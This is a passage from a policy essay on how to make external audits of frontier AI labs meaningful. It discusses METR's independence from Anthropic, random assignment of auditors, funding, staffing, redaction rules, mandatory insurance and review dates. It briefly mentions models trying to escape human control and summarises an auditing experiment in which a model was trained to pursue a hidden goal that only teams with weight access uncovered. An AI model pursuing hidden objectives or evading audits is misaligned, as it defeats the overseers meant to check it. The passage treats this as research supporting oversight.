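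Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. Kwak thought ties like these could lead officials to adopt an industry's outlook.

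METR's record, however, doesn't look like that of a captured auditor. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report. METR disagreed with the company again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

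These criticisms are stronger evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly than against the charge that it has no power. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access after a harsh review, or if METR's reviews became consistently milder than those of evaluators without such ties, that would be strong evidence of dependence.

### Which safeguards would work for AI?

The Gujarat system could work for AI audits if labs paid into a common fund and an official assigned the auditors. Anthropic's June plan mentions random assignment as an option. The main obstacle is that few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them would have conflicts of interest with particular labs. Officials could still choose at random among the auditors without a conflict, and more companies might enter the market if they didn't first have to persuade a lab to hire them.

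Repeating a measurement to check it is harder for AI safety than for pollution. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, so two auditors could agree and both be wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" before methods for measuring this risk are settled.

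Officials could test auditors on models with deliberately planted flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. The experiment used a single model with an artificial flaw, but the result suggests that a law requiring audits should also specify what access auditors get.

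Public funding would free auditors from their clients, but it could make them depend on politicians. A legislature that wanted weaker enforcement could cut the budget without repealing any rule. A compulsory levy on labs would be harder to cut, but an agency funded this way could still lose money if labs could choose which agency to pay. Banks funded the Office of Thrift Supervision through a levy, for example, but they could switch to another regulator.

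A regulator also needs staff who can tell when a company's explanation doesn't make sense. Higher pay would help recruit them. Waiting periods before they could join a lab would reduce conflicts of interest, but long ones would put off good candidates, who might lose touch with a field that changes every few months. A shorter ban on working for a company that the official had personally overseen would probably deter fewer experts.

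Cotra would rather have labs publish their evidence, so that many researchers could argue about it and develop better standards. Some details can't be published because they would help people build weapons or help competitors catch up. Labs could still give an unredacted version to a government agency and publish a list of what they had removed and why, as METR did for its own assessment. If an official could overrule redactions that only spared the company embarrassment, the arrangement would be a much stronger safeguard than the present system, in which the lab decides what to remove.

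Insurers could provide another check, because they lose money when a client causes an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that governments require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. Such an insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. Insurance has a mixed record in other industries, where some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so insurers would have less incentive to prevent them than to prevent losses they could cover.

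Legislators could also set a date for reviewing the rules, because a test that works on this year's AI models may miss the dangers of next year's. By the review date, however, the companies may be the only ones still paying close attention. If a rule expires unless legislators renew it, its opponents can end it just by causing a delay. Keeping the rule in force while an outside body reports on how well it has worked means that opponents have to win a vote to weaken it.
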